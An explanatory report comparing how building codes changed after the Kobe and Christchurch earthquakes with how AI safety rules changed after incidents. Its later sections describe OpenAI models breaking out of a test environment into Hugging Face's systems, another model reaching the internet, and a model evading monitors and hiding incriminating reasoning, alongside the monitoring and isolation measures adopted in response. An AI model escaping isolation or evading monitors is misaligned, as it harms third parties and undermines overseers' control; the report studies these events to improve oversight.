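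*Analysis of Damage of Steel Reinforced Concrete Building Frames*, by Minami, Sakai and Matsui, gives damage rates from data on 1,307 buildings in and around Kobe made of steel-reinforced concrete, which is concrete cast around a steel skeleton. Of the 134 completed by 1970, 40 (30 per cent) collapsed or suffered severe damage, as did 30 of the 132 (23 per cent) completed from 1971 to 1974. Of the 618 completed from 1981 onwards, 18 (3 per cent) suffered severe damage and none collapsed.

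The small improvement in the early 1970s fits the history of the rules, since this type of building had its own design standard, and the main revision of its shear rules came only in 1975. But builders were also replacing skeletons made from a lattice of small steel pieces with solid H-shaped sections, which had done better in tests. The 1981 code encouraged this change, so the data cannot separate the effects of the code's strength rules from those of better skeletons.

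### What else differed between old and new buildings

Shaking varied greatly over short distances. Chung and colleagues report that peak ground acceleration fell from more than 0.8 *g* near the fault to less than 0.25 *g* about 20 kilometres away, and that soft soil made the shaking stronger. Collapsed concrete and steel buildings clustered in a belt about 25 kilometres long but only 200 to 300 metres wide. If older buildings were more likely to be in that belt, they would have fared worse than newer ones under any code.

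Minami and colleagues' figures allow a partial check. They give separate numbers for Sannomiya, a badly hit business district in central Kobe, and subtracting these from the totals gives the numbers for everywhere else. The table shows how many buildings collapsed or were severely damaged.

| Area | Completed by 1974 | Completed from 1981 | Old rate ÷ new rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sannomiya | 38 of 70 (54%) | 6 of 62 (10%) | 5.6 |
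| Elsewhere | 32 of 196 (16%) | 12 of 556 (2%) | 7.6 |
| Whole survey | 70 of 266 (26%) | 18 of 618 (3%) | 9.0 |

About a quarter of the older buildings were in Sannomiya, but only a tenth of the newer ones were. Location therefore exaggerates the gap in damage between older and newer buildings in the whole survey, but a large gap remains within each area. Height may also distort the comparison. Nearly all the buildings that collapsed or were severely damaged had between seven and twelve storeys, while most of those with fewer than six escaped such damage, whatever their age.

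The effect of the code is especially hard to separate from the effect of ageing in wooden houses. *今後の課題と提言*, the conclusions of a survey of houses in the region, reports heavy or moderate damage in 11.5 per cent of houses up to 15 years old and 45.3 per cent of older ones. The 15-year cutoff falls in 1980, so the older group is almost the same as the houses built before the new code. The older houses also had more rot and termite damage. Location mattered at least as much as age. In Higashinada, a ward of Kobe close to the fault, 40 per cent of the houses surveyed had heavy damage, against about 1 per cent in Amagasaki, which is farther away.

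Two apartment blocks allow a cleaner comparison. Hyogo Prefecture, the regional government, had built these similar 11-storey concrete blocks on the same site, one just before the 1981 revision and one just after, so their age, soil and ground shaking were nearly the same. Seo, Kurita and colleagues (2004), in *Interpretation on Some of Principal Structural Damage During the 1995 Kobe Earthquake*, questioned the residents. Those in the older block reported stronger shaking, worse cracks and front doors that jammed shut, and they stayed away from home for longer. But this is a single pair, and the evidence comes mostly from residents' memories. Nobody had surveyed the two structures thoroughly before the prefecture repaired them.

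Overall, there is good evidence that the revisions reduced collapses of concrete buildings, but weaker evidence of how much each one contributed.

### Where the newer rules fell short

Several concrete buildings that met the 1981 code collapsed at open ground floors. Muguruma and colleagues note that the code penalised a storey that was much more flexible than the others, but measured flexibility before any damage. A storey could therefore pass and still be much weaker than those above it. In their computer models of eight-storey buildings, movement concentrated in the weakest storey even when it met the assumed minimum strength, because the other storeys were 1.4 or 1.8 times as strong. They also warn that even a strength of 0.675*W* may be too little if one brittle column breaks before the others reach their full strength.

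Teraoka, Shimanuki and colleagues (1996), in *An Investigation and Analysis on a Nine-story Steel Building*, describe a steel frame built in central Kobe in 1989 that was severely damaged at many of its welded joints. The government's Building Research Institute surveyed about 630 steel buildings, including undamaged ones, in a badly shaken part of the city. Reis and Bonowitz report that columns, braces and column bases suffered significantly less damage in those built after 1981, but the joints between beams and columns did no better.

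The 1971 and 1981 revisions responded mainly to failures of concrete structures. Steel buildings had suffered little in earlier Japanese earthquakes, so engineers had no comparable reason to doubt the welds. Kobe's joints performed better than Northridge's in one respect, because many of the beams yielded before they broke. Some of the damage was also within what the code accepted. The severe earthquake defined in the code had a peak ground acceleration of 0.3 to 0.4 *g*, and one Kobe station recorded more than 0.8 *g*.

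The most alarming figure for steel is the SAC Joint Venture's claim, in its project description, that 10 per cent of the steel buildings in Kobe designed to current Japanese standards collapsed. The SAC Joint Venture gives no source for the figure, and the Japanese surveys do not support it.

SAC's figure may come from the Architectural Institute of Japan's *Reconnaissance Report on Damage to Steel Building Structures* (1995), which has the closest match, but this is a guess. The institute's team examined 988 steel buildings and rated 90, or 9 per cent, as collapsed. The sample contained only damaged buildings, which pushes the rate up, and many of them were designed under older rules. It also left out old buildings made of thin steel sections, many of which had collapsed. So the 9 per cent is not a collapse rate for modern steel buildings, or for Kobe's steel buildings in general.

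The Building Research Institute's survey is better evidence. About 17 per cent of the steel buildings it covered collapsed or were severely damaged, and the rate for those designed to the 1981 code was about a third of the rate for older ones. If half of these buildings were designed to the 1981 code, the rates would be roughly 9 per cent for them and 26 per cent for the older ones. A figure near 10 per cent is therefore plausible for collapse and severe damage combined in the worst-hit districts, but not for collapse alone across the city.

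In a report SAC commissioned, Reis and Bonowitz say that no building that used the most recent design and construction practices collapsed. That may be slightly too favourable, because the Architectural Institute of Japan lists three collapsed buildings with square-tube columns and full-depth welds, a combination common by the 1980s, but does not give their construction dates.

### What Japan concluded

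Most Japanese investigators saw older buildings as the main danger. Seo and colleagues went furthest, writing that there was "no reason to improve the existing building code". The soft-storey collapses and broken steel joints are evidence against that conclusion. A government committee was more cautious in 1995, judging the 1981 method broadly adequate but telling designers to avoid weak storeys and calling for more careful construction and inspection.

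The changes that followed reflected both concerns. Japan passed a law in 1995 to promote retrofits. In 1996 the Architectural Institute of Japan revised its specification for making steel frames. Many fractures had started at the edges of access holes, which fabricators cut near the end of a beam to make room for the weld, so the institute recommended smaller holes.

In 1998 parliament amended the Building Standard Law. The amendment prepared the way for performance-based design, introduced an inspection partway through construction and let private firms carry out inspections. Inspection needed attention. Maki and Hayashi report that only 43 per cent of new buildings in Hyogo had a final inspection in 1996, and that Kobe had 26 building officials for 7,915 new buildings in 1998, or about 300 each.

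### Which rule did each building follow?

The poor inspection record also weakens the evidence about the code. A building's date shows which code its builder should have followed, but not whether the builder followed it. If some of the newer buildings that failed did not meet the 1981 code, the surveys make that code look worse than it was.

Surveyors sometimes had to estimate when a building was built. 服部's *調査記録（構造班）*, the log of a survey by architects in February 1995, explains how the teams sorted buildings into three generations of rules. They looked for a date on the cornerstone. If there was none, they judged from wear, the style of the window frames and, where broken concrete had exposed the steel, the spacing of the hoops. This could bias the result by wrongly assigning damaged buildings to the older rules, since hoops are visible only in damaged buildings and damage may make a building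 look older than it is. The architects also recorded undamaged buildings, which they needed to calculate damage rates.

A building's construction date also doesn't show whether it was later changed. Hyogo Prefecture's *兵庫県耐震改修促進計画（資料編）* (2026), the data volume of a draft retrofit plan, still sorts homes by whether they were built before June 1981. It estimates that in 2023 the prefecture had about 530,000 occupied homes from before that date, but that only 198,000 of them lacked adequate earthquake resistance. Judging by date alone would therefore misclassify most of the older homes.

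An AI model's release date is an even poorer guide to the rules, because a developer can change the safeguards after release or use different ones in different products. A useful record would identify the exact version of the model, the version of the safety framework that applied when the developer trained and released it, and any exceptions. It would also include capability test results, with enough detail for someone else to repeat the tests, and a dated log of the safeguards in operation, such as isolation, monitoring and filters on what the model may answer. For an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, the developer's log would contain little information about copies that other people run.

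The record must also cover use that went well, because incident counts alone can hide a change in the rate. Suppose a developer makes monitoring compulsory during training and counts two escapes in the year before the change and two in the year after. If it did 1,000 training runs in the first year and 10,000 in the second, the rate fell from 2 per thousand runs to 0.2. The true improvement could be larger, since monitoring may reveal escapes that would have gone unnoticed before. Developers should therefore state in each incident report how they found out.

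At Kobe, the buildings under the newest rules were also the least worn, which made the rules look better. Comparisons between old and new AI models can have the opposite bias, because the models under the newest rules are often the most capable, which can make the rules look worse. Developers can avoid this bias by running the same model through the same test, once with the old safeguards and once with the new ones. This would deliberately create the kind of comparison that Hyogo's two apartment blocks provided by chance.

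## How did New Zealand re-estimate the hazard after the Christchurch earthquakes?

The September 2010 earthquake increased the hazard in Christchurch by making further earthquakes more frequent for years. In May 2011, less than three months after the deadliest shock, the government raised the number used to set design forces there by 36 per cent. New buildings would stand for 50 years or more, but part of the danger would fade long before then.

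### Faults hidden under gravel

All the main earthquakes came from faults that nobody had known to be active. The Canterbury Earthquakes Royal Commission's *Seismicity, Soils and the Seismic Design of Buildings* (2012), the first volume of its final report, gives the strongest horizontal shaking that instruments recorded in the city centre during each earthquake.

| Date | Magnitude | Distance to city-centre instruments | Peak horizontal shaking |
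|---|---|---|---|
| 4 September 2010 | 7.1 | 20–22 km | 0.3 *g* |
| 26 December 2010 | 4.7 | 2–3 km | 0.4 *g* |
| 22 February 2011 | 6.2 | 5–9 km | 0.7 *g* |
| 13 June 2011 | 6.0 | 9–10 km | 0.4 *g* |
| 23 December 2011 | 5.8 and 5.9 | 10–15 km | 0.3 and 0.4 *g* |

The September earthquake was by far the largest, but distance weakened its effect on the city. The small December 2010 shock was almost directly under the city centre and produced higher peak shaking there, although the strong shaking lasted less than two seconds.

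Geologists had missed the faults because rivers had buried the bedrock of the Canterbury Plains under 200 to 600 metres of gravel, and a fault that rarely moves leaves little trace at the surface. By 1998 a regional study had raised the number of documented active faults from eight to more than 100, but had not found these faults. The Commission estimated that the September and February faults each rupture less than once in 8,000 years. The evidence for the February fault was that nearby cliffs showed no sign of earlier large rockfalls in that time.

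GNS Science added the fault that ruptured in September to its 2010 update of the national model. This barely changed the estimate for Christchurch because the fault ruptures so rarely. The later earthquakes on other faults mattered much more to the estimate. They were not strictly aftershocks, which occur on the same fault as the main shock, but the Commission judged that the September earthquake had probably triggered them.

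GNS Science searched a world catalogue going back to 1900 to see how unusual the February earthquake's distance and delay were. Its epicentre was 42 kilometres from the September one, and in 38 per cent of the sequences examined the largest aftershock was more than 50 kilometres away. The delay of five and a half months was less common, since only 17 per cent had a major aftershock after more than six months. That is still too many for a city to treat half a year without a disaster as proof that the danger has passed.

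### Why a constant rate no longer worked

The national hazard model used the same earthquake rate for every year. After September 2010, the true rate around Christchurch was falling but still much higher than the model's.

A hypothetical city shows the size of the error. Suppose damaging shaking normally occurs there 0.002 times a year. A large earthquake raises the rate to 0.02, and the extra part then fades with a time constant of five years:

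*r*(*t*) = 0.002 + 0.018 e^(−*t*/5)

Over 50 years, the expected number of damaging events is 0.10 from the normal rate plus 0.09 from the temporary rise, which gives a 17 per cent chance of at least one. An analyst would report 10 per cent if they ignored the rise, or 63 per cent if they assumed that the rate would stay at 0.02 a year.

The 50-year average of 0.0038 a year gives the right total and is good enough for choosing the strength of a beam. But the expected number in the first year alone is 0.018, nearly five times the average, so someone who used the average to decide whether to reopen a cracked building next week would underestimate the hazard.

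*Design Spectra for the Reconstruction of Christchurch* (McVerry, Gerstenberger and colleagues, 2012) describes how GNS Science re-estimated the hazard by combining three models of future earthquakes. STEP forecasts aftershocks, and its forecast rate falls quickly. EEPAS, short for "Every Earthquake a Precursor According to Scale", treats each earthquake as slightly raising the chance of larger ones, an effect that fades over years. PPE assumes a rate that is constant over time but higher near past earthquakes.

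The team divided the region into small squares and the earthquakes into narrow bands of magnitude. For the first year they used STEP alone. For each later year they averaged STEP and EEPAS, then used the larger of that average and the PPE rate. If STEP gave 0.04 earthquakes, EEPAS 0.02 and PPE 0.01, they would use the average, 0.03. If the average later fell to 0.005, they would use the PPE rate, 0.01. They then averaged the resulting rates over 50 years and added the contribution of known faults, most of them far from the city.

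Taking the larger figure was cautious because it kept the forecast from falling below the constant rate. McVerry and colleagues think this may have been the first time anyone had used such earthquake forecasts to set design rules.

The team also raised its estimate of how strongly each earthquake would shake the city. Instruments within about 10 kilometres of the ruptures had recorded stronger shaking than the old model predicted, so the team assumed future earthquakes would be shallower and multiplied their predicted shaking by a correction factor. The team used this factor because it was available and did not claim that the factor described the true cause. The new estimate combined a temporary rise in the danger with a possibly permanent correction to the old model.

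### From 0.22 to 0.30

New Zealand's earthquake standard, NZS 1170.5, calculates the design shaking for a building by multiplying four numbers:

design shaking = *C* × *Z* × *R* × *N*

*C* depends on the soil and on the building's natural period, the time it takes to sway back and forth once. *Z*, the hazard factor, scales the result to the shaking expected in that place. *R* adjusts for the return period, and *N* for any major fault nearby. *Z* was 0.22 in Christchurch, compared with 0.13 in Auckland and 0.4 in Wellington.

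The Department of Building and Housing, MBIE's predecessor, raised the Christchurch value to 0.30 on 19 May 2011. It did so by amending B1/VM1, an official method for showing that a structure complies with the Building Code, rather than the standard itself. The New Zealand Gazette's *Notice of Urgent Amendment to Compliance Document B1* (2011) put the change into force on the day of publication. The law allowed the department to act first and consult within six months. A later Gazette notice asked for comments by 31 October, and the department confirmed the amendment on 17 November, two days before the six months ran out.

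The amended text, building.govt.nz's *Verification Method B1/VM1* (2011), attributes the change to a heightened risk of earthquakes "over the next few decades". It describes the new factor as "pending further research" and applies it only to structures that sway with a period below 1.5 seconds, which includes most buildings of up to about ten storeys. Designers of structures with longer periods had to commission their own investigation.

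If everything else stays the same, the design force rises in proportion to *Z*:

0.30 / 0.22 = 1.36

A building previously designed for a sideways force of 10 per cent of its weight would now have to be designed for 13.6 per cent. The new factor was a minimum for the whole region, so the value for the small town of Akaroa nearly doubled from 0.16. The department also raised *R* for the serviceability limit state from 0.25 to 0.33, because aftershocks would make moderate shaking more frequent. Together the two changes multiplied the forces for that limit state by 1.36 × 1.32, or about 1.8.

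Even the new value was lower than the shaking the city had felt in February. According to McVerry and colleagues, that shaking was generally about double the old 500-year design level near the centre, or a *Z* of about 0.44. GNS Science and University of Canterbury (2011) told the Commission that the equivalent *Z* was about 0.4 or more. By these estimates, the February shaking was between a third and a half stronger than the new design level.

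That comparison doesn't account for how long the shaking lasted. Shorter shaking does less damage, and the Commission suggested multiplying the February figures by 0.78 to allow for the earthquake's moderate magnitude. With that adjustment, the shaking was about 1.6 times the old design level and 15 per cent above the new one. The 0.78 is doubtful because the formula behind it seems to come from research on liquefaction, in which wet soil behaves like a liquid when shaken. The Commission asked for a better formula.

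It does not follow that 0.30 was too low, since the code accepts that rare shaking will exceed the design level.

The evidence for 0.30 was still provisional. Gerstenberger, McVerry and colleagues (2011) called their figures "preliminary" in *Update of the Z-factor for Christchurch considering earthquake clustering*, and the estimate changed several times in the next year.

| When | What the estimate covers | *Z* |
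|---|---|---|
| Before the earthquakes | Constant long-term rate | 0.22 |
| May 2011 | Average over 50 years | 0.30 |
| October 2011 | Average over 50 years | 0.34–0.41 |
| October 2011 | The next 12 months only | 0.48 |
| Early 2012 | Average over 50 years | about 0.30 |

The October increase came partly from the June earthquake, which restarted the aftershock forecast, and partly from changes to software settings. GNS Science then asked a panel of 12 scientists 50 questions about the model. Their answers cut the forecast earthquake rates to about two thirds of the June 2011 figures in the short term and one third in the long term, although the effect on expected shaking was smaller. The legal value stayed at 0.30 throughout. If the department had followed every new estimate, designers would have had to raise and then lower the value in their calculations within about a year.

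### Causes of death other than the hazard

Raising the hazard factor straight after the September earthquake would have saved very few of the 185 people who died in February, because the factor governs new designs and the buildings that failed were already standing. The Commission counted 115 deaths in the Canterbury Television (CTV) building, 18 in the Pyne Gould Corporation building and 42 from the failure of other buildings. The other ten deaths had causes such as rockfalls.

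The CTV building, a concrete office block designed in 1986, accounts for 62 per cent of the deaths. In a separate volume on the building, the Commission found that the design had not met the rules of its time and that the city council should not have issued a permit. Strong shaking also contributed, since the block had survived the September earthquake, when shaking in the city centre was roughly at the design level. But apart from these two blocks, modern office buildings generally protected the people inside during the same February earthquake.

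When a sound rule is breached, the remedy is better checks, in this case of designs and designers. MBIE's *Responses to the Canterbury Earthquakes Royal Commission recommendations* (2017) describes a 2014 review that found the regulatory system did not ensure that competent people designed large buildings. The system relied on the profession to regulate itself, without enough checks.

### How the Royal Commission worked

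The government appointed the Commission, made up of a judge and two engineers, on 11 April 2011. It had to examine a representative sample of buildings in central Christchurch and judge whether the country's rules for city-centre buildings were adequate. A representative sample includes buildings that did well, so investigators can look for how they differed from those that failed.

Much of the physical evidence from the CTV building survived by luck, because a few engineers documented the debris on their own initiative, according to the Commission's summary on the news site Scoop. No official system existed for this, and the Commission recommended guidelines for future investigations.

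The Canterbury Earthquakes Royal Commission asked GNS Science for a report on the hazard, published it online, and had two Californian professors review it before the October 2011 hearing. In *Interim Report Section 3*, delivered that month, the Commission declined to say why the CTV building had collapsed because it had not yet heard evidence. But it recommended immediate changes where delay could endanger lives, including changes to the design of stairs, which had collapsed in several tall buildings without killing anyone. It promised to reconsider them if later evidence justified it.

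For stairs, the Commission first proposed a new limit state for the largest earthquake considered possible. Its final report replaced this with a simpler rule that stairs must survive 1.5 times the sideways movement between floors already calculated for the ultimate limit state.

The review was also cautious about the new hazard factor and listed six points that needed more work. One was that GNS Science appeared to have averaged the shaking in two horizontal directions, which gives a lower estimate than using the stronger direction, as the existing standard did. At the hearing a week later, GNS Science reported that it had switched to the stronger direction, which was one of the software changes behind the October increase. The department had published 0.30 before the Commission's outside review, which found a problem with the calculation.

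The first three volumes of the final report, published in June 2012, covered what designers needed for the rebuild, and the other four followed later that year. On the hazard, the Commission concluded that the country could have confidence in GNS Science and in the process for setting *Z*. It asked for more research into hidden faults near cities, better rules for vertical shaking and a new *C* for Christchurch's deep soils. It also warned against assuming that an aftershock will do less damage than the earthquake before it.

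This verdict was a fair judgment of the process, since a single rare rupture is weak evidence against the old estimate and GNS Science revised its work when reviewers found problems. The number itself warrants less confidence because it ranged from 0.30 to 0.41 within five months.

### What the government adopted

The government accepted all 70 recommendations in the first three volumes, according to *Managing earthquake-prone buildings*, a post by one of its members of parliament (Woodhouse, 2012). It took longer to consider the remaining 119 because many needed new policy or legislation, including a law on earthquake-prone buildings.

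Technical changes took years even after the government had accepted them. McGuigan, Stannard and colleagues (2017), in *The Continued Response of the New Zealand Government to the Canterbury Earthquakes*, report that the amendment to NZS 1170.5 came out in September 2016, more than four years after the Commission asked for it. They expected the matching amendment on concrete in early 2017. By then MBIE had also trained more than 400 people to inspect buildings after an emergency, and the engineers' professional body had a new code of ethics that covered the duty to report dangerous structures. MBIE was still working on the regulation of engineers, the reform most relevant to the CTV building.

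The department made the emergency change to *Z* in 86 days because it only had to replace a few numbers in a document it controlled. The later amendments took longer because committees had to settle new methods. Wider revisions are slower still. Property Council New Zealand's *Simply Seismic* forecasts that a Building Code update based on the 2022 national hazard model will not come until the early 2030s.

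### Did the haste slow the rebuild?

Builders and designers had reason to worry about fast changes to the building code. The New Zealand construction magazine *Build* ran the headline *Hasty Code changes may slow recovery*. RNZ's *Brownlee wants quick action on building standards* (2011) reported that Gerry Brownlee, the minister in charge of the recovery, wanted quick action on the interim report but warned against "slapped-up decisions" that would cost people in the long run.

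Some evidence supports the objection. Kelvin Zuo, Suzanne Wilkinson and Jeff Seadon interviewed people about how new rules affected house building in the region. In Build's *Rule changes* (2013), they report that Building Code changes generally slow recovery because firms need time to understand the requirements, find different equipment and work with new subcontractors. But two thirds of the interviewees who mentioned the Code changes called them necessary and practical and said they improved the industry. The article does not give the number of interviews or measure the delay. Interviewees also complained about slow insurance payouts and land zoning, so the Code was only one of several causes of delay.

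Acting fast is easier to justify for the hazard factor than for most rules. The recovery authority expected about 1,100 demolitions in the city centre, and the replacement buildings would stand for decades. Every month under the old factor would have added buildings that owners might later have to strengthen at much greater expense. The Commission also found that an increase of this size did not appear to raise construction costs significantly, though it could not estimate the cost of its other recommendations. A provisional factor also gave designers a number to use, whereas the testing rule after Northridge had no agreed pass mark for months.

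### When should a temporary rise change a permanent standard?

Whether a temporary rise in hazard should change a standard depends on how long the rise will last compared with the life of what the standard governs. McVerry and colleagues list the periods that mattered in Christchurch: months for deciding whether people could return to homes below unstable cliffs, one or a few years for insurance and for safety during reconstruction, and 50 years for the design of new buildings. If the danger will be gone in six months, closing a street or emptying a building makes more sense than changing the design code. The raised earthquake rate in Christchurch was likely to last for decades, so it belonged in the code as well.

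The hazard in the early years was up to 50 per cent higher than the 50-year average and would take about 15 years to fall to that level. Someone who worked in a new office in 2013 therefore faced more risk than the code normally accepts. The department could have removed that extra risk by requiring designs for the 12-month figure of 0.48, but owners would have paid for strength that their buildings would not need for most of their lives. The average was the better choice for new construction, provided that officials protected people during the worst years with temporary measures such as cordons and closures.

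A rule based on a fading hazard also needs a review date. In the hypothetical city above, a building designed right after the large earthquake faces an average of 0.19 damaging events over its 50-year life. One designed 20 years later faces 0.102, almost the normal figure of 0.10, so its owner has no reason to pay for protection against the temporary rise in hazard.

New Zealand has removed only part of its emergency change. building.govt.nz's *1st edition, amendment 15* shows that the raised serviceability factor ended on 1 January 2017, but the hazard factor *Z* stayed at 0.30. Keeping it may be justified because Christchurch's soils and nearby faults will make future shaking stronger than the old model predicted. But readers can't tell from a single number how much of the increase came from that lasting correction and how much from aftershocks. If the department had published the two parts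 separately in 2011, later officials could have removed the aftershock part and kept the correction.

AI developers can likewise separate temporary dangers from lasting ones. If someone publishes a trick for getting past a model's safeguards, the danger peaks quickly and falls once the developer blocks the trick, so a restriction with an expiry date is suitable. A model's new ability to carry out attacks does not fade, so it calls for a lasting change to the standard. Averaging would fail differently for a growing hazard, because it would understate the danger in the final year, when the hazard is greatest. If a model becomes more dangerous as people build better tools around it, its safeguards should match the highest level of danger expected before the next review.

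## How have AI safety rules been revised after incidents so far?

When an AI model causes an incident, the company that built it is usually the first to investigate and change the rules. OpenAI did both after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. It tightened its practices within weeks, but by early December it did not appear to have published the new framework it had promised. Laws in California and the European Union now require developers to report certain incidents, but leave most technical rules to the companies.

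### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that there were warnings before its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. In late May, an internal team saw a model reach the internet without permission. The security team opened an incident on 5 July, and the tests resumed after the team had closed some of the gaps. The leaders of that response did not know how significant the May event was.

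| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees a model reach the internet without permission |
| 5 July | The security team opens an incident; hacking tests later resume |
| 19–21 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the break-in, and it discloses its role |
| 7 August | OpenAI says it cannot rule out that Astra is at the Critical threshold |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a training pause, compulsory monitoring and a rewrite of its framework |
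| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its incident report; METR and Redwood Research publish their own |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest training run |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra |
| 20 September – 1 October | OpenAI pauses training again after another model reaches the internet |
| 18 November | OpenAI describes its revised safeguards in a single document |

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first stopped running its most capable models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, and let each kind of work resume only after checking it. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and held back its largest planned run for longer. Los Angeles had likewise suspended the welded joint before anyone had a full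 replacement. But OpenAI could decide for itself what counted as passing its checks, which made restarting easier and gave outsiders little means of verifying the decision.

The most important lasting change was to monitoring. OpenAI already monitored many of its largest training runs and most of its employees' use of coding models, but not the tests that led to the break-in. Compulsory monitoring now covers tests too, whenever a model at or above Sol's level uses tools. Simple detectors pass anything suspicious to slower, more expensive AI investigators. If the system raises a highest-priority alert, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

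Monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the inference compute being monitored. Inference means running a model, as opposed to updating its parameters. If a training run spends 60 per cent of its computing on inference, and the system monitors all of it, monitoring adds 0.2 × 60, or 12 per cent, to the run's computing. The increase across all of OpenAI's computing is therefore less than 20 per cent, but still large enough to give a company under pressure a reason to monitor less.

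OpenAI also changed how it trains models. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, yet they rarely gave up, and some took greater risks the longer they tried. The new training rewards models for recognising that a task is broken or impossible and then stopping or asking for help. The company is writing clearer rules on who must respond to a warning, who can stop a run and who can approve its restart.

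### The break-in and Astra were separate causes

OpenAI gives two causes for these changes, although news reports tended to present them as a response to the break-in. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, a model that had played no part in the break-in.

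OpenAI has not always given the Hugging Face break-in and Astra's abilities the same weight as reasons for its new safeguards. It told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Eight days later it wrote that it was strengthening them in response to the incident and, separately, to Astra's abilities. The second account fits the events better. The suspension came directly after the break-in, before the Astra results, and the new training on impossible tasks addresses behaviour that investigators found in the break-in. The Astra finding led OpenAI to monitor every use of that model with tools, not only in training and testing, and to require its strictest isolation for Astra and for hacking research.

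Astra was a bigger factor in OpenAI's rewrite of its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* links the rewrite to models reaching thresholds that were hypothetical when OpenAI wrote them.

The framework performed very differently in the two cases. With Astra, it worked roughly as intended. Tests found a dangerous ability before release, and a threshold written in advance led to stricter safeguards. The break-in, by contrast, exposed a gap in the company's rules. If OpenAI had responded only to Astra, it could have tightened the rules for Critical models and left models like Sol under the arrangements that had just failed.

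### Has OpenAI published the new framework?

OpenAI does not appear to have published a new Preparedness Framework by early December 2026, more than 100 days after announcing the rewrite. On 1 September, two weeks after the announcement, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release under the existing framework. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It also said the company was working on "a framework to codify these practices", but it is unclear whether this is the new Preparedness Framework.

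OpenAI published the first version of its framework in December 2023, and its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the second, dated 15 April 2025. Axios may be right that most of the text goes back to 2023, but the second version made a change relevant to the break-in. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, it divided dangerous abilities into two groups. Hacking went into the "tracked" group, which has established safety procedures. Getting round safety mechanisms went into a "research" group, for risks that OpenAI did not yet understand or could not yet test well. The break-in involved both abilities, but the framework had firm rules only for hacking.

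The best guide to what has changed is OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the document divides a model's life into three stages. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust training alone to make a model behave safely. When employees start using a model for real work, its own behaviour matters more because it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. After release, OpenAI also looks for misuse across many accounts. A model must pass a safety review before each new stage.

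Two of these practices go further than the August rules. OpenAI now monitors every research run of a frontier model, including runs without tools. It also investigates every safeguard failure, even if no one was harmed, and publishes the results where it considers this possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose a case for publication, and an internal safety group settles any disagreements.

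These are improvements, but a description of current practice is weaker than a framework. A framework can state the conditions under which the company must stop, so outsiders can later check whether it did. If OpenAI changes an ordinary practice without updating the description, outsiders may not notice.

### Why did the old rules fail?

OpenAI underestimated the model, but the monitoring rule was a larger part of the problem because it made monitoring depend on that estimate. If OpenAI had required monitoring in every test of dangerous abilities, the same misjudgement would have done much less damage.

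OpenAI's own experiments support this reading. After the break-in, it repeated the hacking test with the instructions and software that ChatGPT adds to the model, and the tendency to attack surrounding systems fell by a factor of more than 100. It also ran its current monitoring on records of the incident and found that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face. OpenAI already had strong protections for its customers but had not required all of them in its own tests.

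The framework's thresholds had a similar weakness. The framework requires safeguards during development, as well as before release, once a model reaches Critical. OpenAI had rated Sol one level lower, at High, and the unreleased model behind most of the break-in was about the same size. If that model also belonged at High, it was below the level at which the strictest development rules apply.

There is less evidence that anyone broke a sound rule. OpenAI had a response plan for AI incidents, and it concedes that it should have acted sooner on some of the early signs. Staff seem to have applied the plan poorly, which calls for practice and clear authority more than for new rules.

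The test environment also resembled a legacy system. OpenAI had checked its isolation before the break-in, but evidently against weaker attackers than the models it later had to contain, which found previously unknown flaws. The demand on an isolated test environment rises each time a developer puts a more capable model inside it, whereas an existing building does not become heavier when engineers learn to design taller ones. A developer therefore needs to recheck the environment before testing each new model, even if the environment has not changed.

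OpenAI also cannot easily call the break-in an accepted risk, even though it had lowered the safeguards on purpose. It gave no estimate beforehand of how likely an escape was, and it later wrote that "this incident should never have occurred".

### How the new rules have performed

Retrospective tests are likely to overstate how well a new safeguard works. OpenAI already knew what the models had done when it improved the monitors it used for its investigation, and a monitor adjusted to one incident will tend to do better on that incident than on the next. The events of September are better evidence than retrospective tests.

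On 20 September, another model in training gained limited internet access. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, 日本時事新聞 reports. In the earlier case, more than seven weeks passed between the first warning and the discovery of the break-in. This time, OpenAI stopped the work after two and a half hours, paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October, and added two independent layers of blocking.

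Detection had improved greatly, but isolation had failed again, and stopping the model was slow. If the alert was of the highest priority, staff should have paused the work within 30 minutes unless they could show it was false. OpenAI now has a central control that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The control speeds up the shutdown but not the decision to order it, and most of September's delay came after a person had started checking.

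Monitoring may also become less reliable as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which the monitors read. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. However, Astra seems to misbehave less. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, the monitors flagged it for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol.

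A fall in flags is hard to interpret when the newer model is also harder to monitor. Suppose one model misbehaves in 10 of every 10,000 runs and the monitors catch 90 per cent of cases, which gives nine flags and one miss. If its successor misbehaves in eight of every 10,000 runs but the monitors catch only half, the result is four flags and four misses. Undetected misbehaviour would have quadrupled even though flags fell by more than half.

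OpenAI has better evidence from another test, which records what the model does and so depends less on its reasoning. The company took the hardest tasks from the original hacking test and left the surrounding security systems as bait. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the bait in 56 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. This suggests a real improvement, at least in situations resembling the July incident. But the compulsory monitoring rule should also set a minimum detection rate, which OpenAI should test for every new model. A rule that only requires a monitor to be running could stay in force after the monitor has stopped working well.

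### Who investigated the break-in?

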